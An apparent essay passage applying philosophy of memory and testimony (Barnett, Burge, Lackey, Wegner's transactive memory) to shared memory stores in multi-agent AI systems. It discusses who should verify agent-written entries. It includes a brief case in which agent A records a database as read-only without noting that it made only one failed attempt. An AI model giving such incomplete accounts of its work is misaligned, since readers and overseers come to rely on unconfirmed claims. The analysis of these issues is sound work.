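### The entry as testimony

The obvious alternative is that Ruth told Otto something in writing. Her entry would then be testimony rather than a record of something Otto once knew, so he would need a reason to trust her.

Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, illustrates the difference between memory and testimony with a detective who examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. The detective later reports this to the chief of police without going over the clues again. The detective's justification still depends on how good the clues were. The chief has never seen them, so his depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, having forgotten the clues and the conclusion, the detective finds "Plum" in an old diary. Barnett argues that the detective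 is now in the chief's position and is reading testimony from a former self.

He supports this with the example of a diary that contains two conclusions, one reached for good reasons and one for bad. The reader has forgotten the reasons and sees only the conclusions. Believing one and doubting the other would be irrational, so the reader must be equally justified in believing either. Ordinary memory is different, because someone who still remembers the bad reasons can reconsider them.

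Otto cannot tell Ruth's entry from his own, so he is no less rational in walking to 51st Street than if he had written the entry himself. But the two entries still differ. Barnett allows that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it preserves his reasons along with his beliefs. When Otto wrote down an address from a trusted source, that source was his reason. He never had a reason for the address that Ruth wrote, so the notebook has no reason of his to preserve. Even someone who accepts that minds extend into notebooks can therefore treat her entry as testimony.

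The philosopher Tyler Burge considers memory and testimony much more alike. According to *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998), a reply to his *Content Preservation* (1993), Burge claims that the memory we use in deductive reasoning and the processes behind verbal communication both merely preserve beliefs. On this view, we may rely on either without first showing that it is reliable, unless we have reason to doubt it, so Otto needs no evidence about Ruth. But Barnett reads Burge as also holding that the speaker's justification passes to the hearer, which would leave Otto's belief unjustified if Ruth had merely guessed. Barnett rejects this because Otto cannot tell which entries to doubt.

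Burge's view describes how people and agents normally behave, and a team that rechecked everything would gain little from sharing. But the view relies on readers having some chance to notice a reason for doubt. A store that drops handwriting, hesitation and failed attempts removes most of the reasons they might have noticed.

Jennifer Lackey questions whether testimony and memory only pass on knowledge that somebody already had. *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999) distinguishes a stronger claim, that every speaker in a chain must know something to pass on knowledge of it, from a weaker one, that at least the first speaker must know it. The chain from A to C meets neither condition, because A only guessed. Even if the database had been read-only, C would have been right by luck. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes the general problem in agent systems,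 where claims come to be treated as knowledge although their justification has no connection to what would make them true.

Lackey's *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) discusses the parallel assumption that memory cannot turn a belief into knowledge if it wasn't knowledge before. In her best-known example about testimony, which Barnett also discusses, a creationist teacher tells her class that humans descended from other hominids, although she doesn't believe it. Lackey holds that the students can still learn this from the teacher. This matters here because it is unclear whether agents believe anything. If Lackey is right, an agent that accurately copies a test result can inform its readers even if it doesn't believe the result. A's entry was faulty because no proper test supported it, whatever A believed.

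### Knowing whom to ask

Ruth could also have helped Otto without writing in his notebook, if he had known she was the one to ask about museums. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this kind of arrangement transactive memory in the 1980s. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) summarises it as a shared understanding of who knows what and how to reach it, and agreement on the information itself. According to *SEAM* (2026), recalling something often becomes a matter of remembering who holds the memory and talking to them.

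Ruth might still have answered "51st Street". But Otto would have known that the address came from her, and could have asked whether she was sure. If she later discovered her mistake, the next person to ask would get the right address, but her entry would stay wrong until someone changed it.

Clark and Chalmers also suggest that another person, such as a waiter, might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals. In their example, the customer trusts the waiter so completely that the waiter's knowledge counts as the customer's own. In transactive memory, by contrast, the customer has to remember that the waiter is the one who knows.

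This only works under certain conditions. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) lists stable specialisation, credibility and a partner that holds its share over time. *Hivemind* (2026) adds that as workloads grow, people stop updating the directory of who knows what. Members can also be wrong about what someone knows, as the agents in the AI Village were about o3 and its mailing list.

Developers use Wegner's term loosely. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, apply it to a shared repository of trajectories, the step-by-step records of how agents carried out tasks. Retrieving these records helped other agents perform better and take fewer steps on simulated household tasks and websites. But agents retrieve the record itself instead of asking whoever produced it, so the repository resembles a library more than one of Wegner's groups. The system in *Scaling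 Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) is closer to the original idea because it keeps profiles of what each agent can do, separate from the memory of past tasks, and consults those profiles when it assigns roles.

### Who should have checked

Whether an agent treats its store as Otto treats his notebook depends on how developers build the agent. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply Clark and Chalmers' conditions to an agent's own store. They argue that speed determines whether the store is available enough, but that whether the agent automatically endorses what is stored depends on the loop, the program that runs the agent step by step. In one of their experiments, agents saved up to 17 items in a very fast store but read it only once per run, which is not how Otto uses his notebook. In another, the software consulted the store before every action and acted on the result, so the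 agent could not ignore the store.

The instructions in Li and colleagues' benchmark had a similar effect because they described the entries as vetted, both to the six agents and to the consumer, even when the policy admitted everything. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people should not automatically endorse a language model's output, so a well-used model is something they consult rather than an extension of their minds. The same caution seems right for an agent that reads another model's notes.

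Suppose B retrieves A's claim without a signature. If the entry is the team's memory, B did nothing wrong by relying on it. A, or the developers who set up the store without an admission policy, should have made sure the claim was checked before it entered the store. If the entry is testimony, B shares the responsibility. B had no author to assess and could judge the claim only by the store's general record. If it didn't know that record, it should have tried the database or described the claim as unconfirmed. An unsigned entry is also useless as transactive memory, because B can't tell whom to ask, and in that case the designers who left out the names are also at fault.

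Whether A signed the entry makes no difference to a reader that endorses everything automatically, but it matters a great deal if the entry is testimony. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), those who invite trust through testimony should be sincere, honest and conscientious. A was sincere, but a conscientious agent would have written that one attempt had failed. B should have considered whether A was in a position to know, and A's limited login was a reason to doubt it. In a transactive system, B would have asked A, or preferably the agent that manages logins. But once the software has cleared A's context, A can add nothing to what it wrote, so a signature is of limited use unless the store also keeps the error message or the record of what A did.

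The hardest case is an entry by an earlier run of the same model. If the software loads an agent's own notes at the start of every session, and the earlier run accepted what it wrote, the notes arguably have all the features of Otto's notebook. In that case, the earlier run should have done the checking. But the new run has neither the evidence nor the conclusion until it reads the note, like the detective with the old diary. The agent may not be to blame for trusting its own mistake, since Barnett rejects that idea for diaries on the grounds that having written an entry doesn't help a reader who has forgotten the reasons for it. On the testimony view, the new run should treat the note as it would a colleague's. It can't ask the earlier run anything, so the note doesn't lead to a source it can consult, as transactive memory requires.

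Sharing a model does not by itself make two runs the same rememberer. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises the question of which of two copies of an agent would be the original, and a team can contain many copies at once. In the Croften benchmark, one model played both agents, but only agent 2 received a web text. If sharing a model were enough, agent 1 would have remembered that text too. Runs of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the note's seeming plausible to the new run is weak evidence that it is accurate.

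Testimony is the best description of all these entries, except perhaps an agent's private notes, so agents should write them that way. *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025) recommends storing the information together with a record that it is testimony and the chain through which it came. A's entry would then read "A reports that the database is read-only, after one failed attempt to change a row", and B's would begin "According to A". C would still find two entries that agree, but could see that both came from A.
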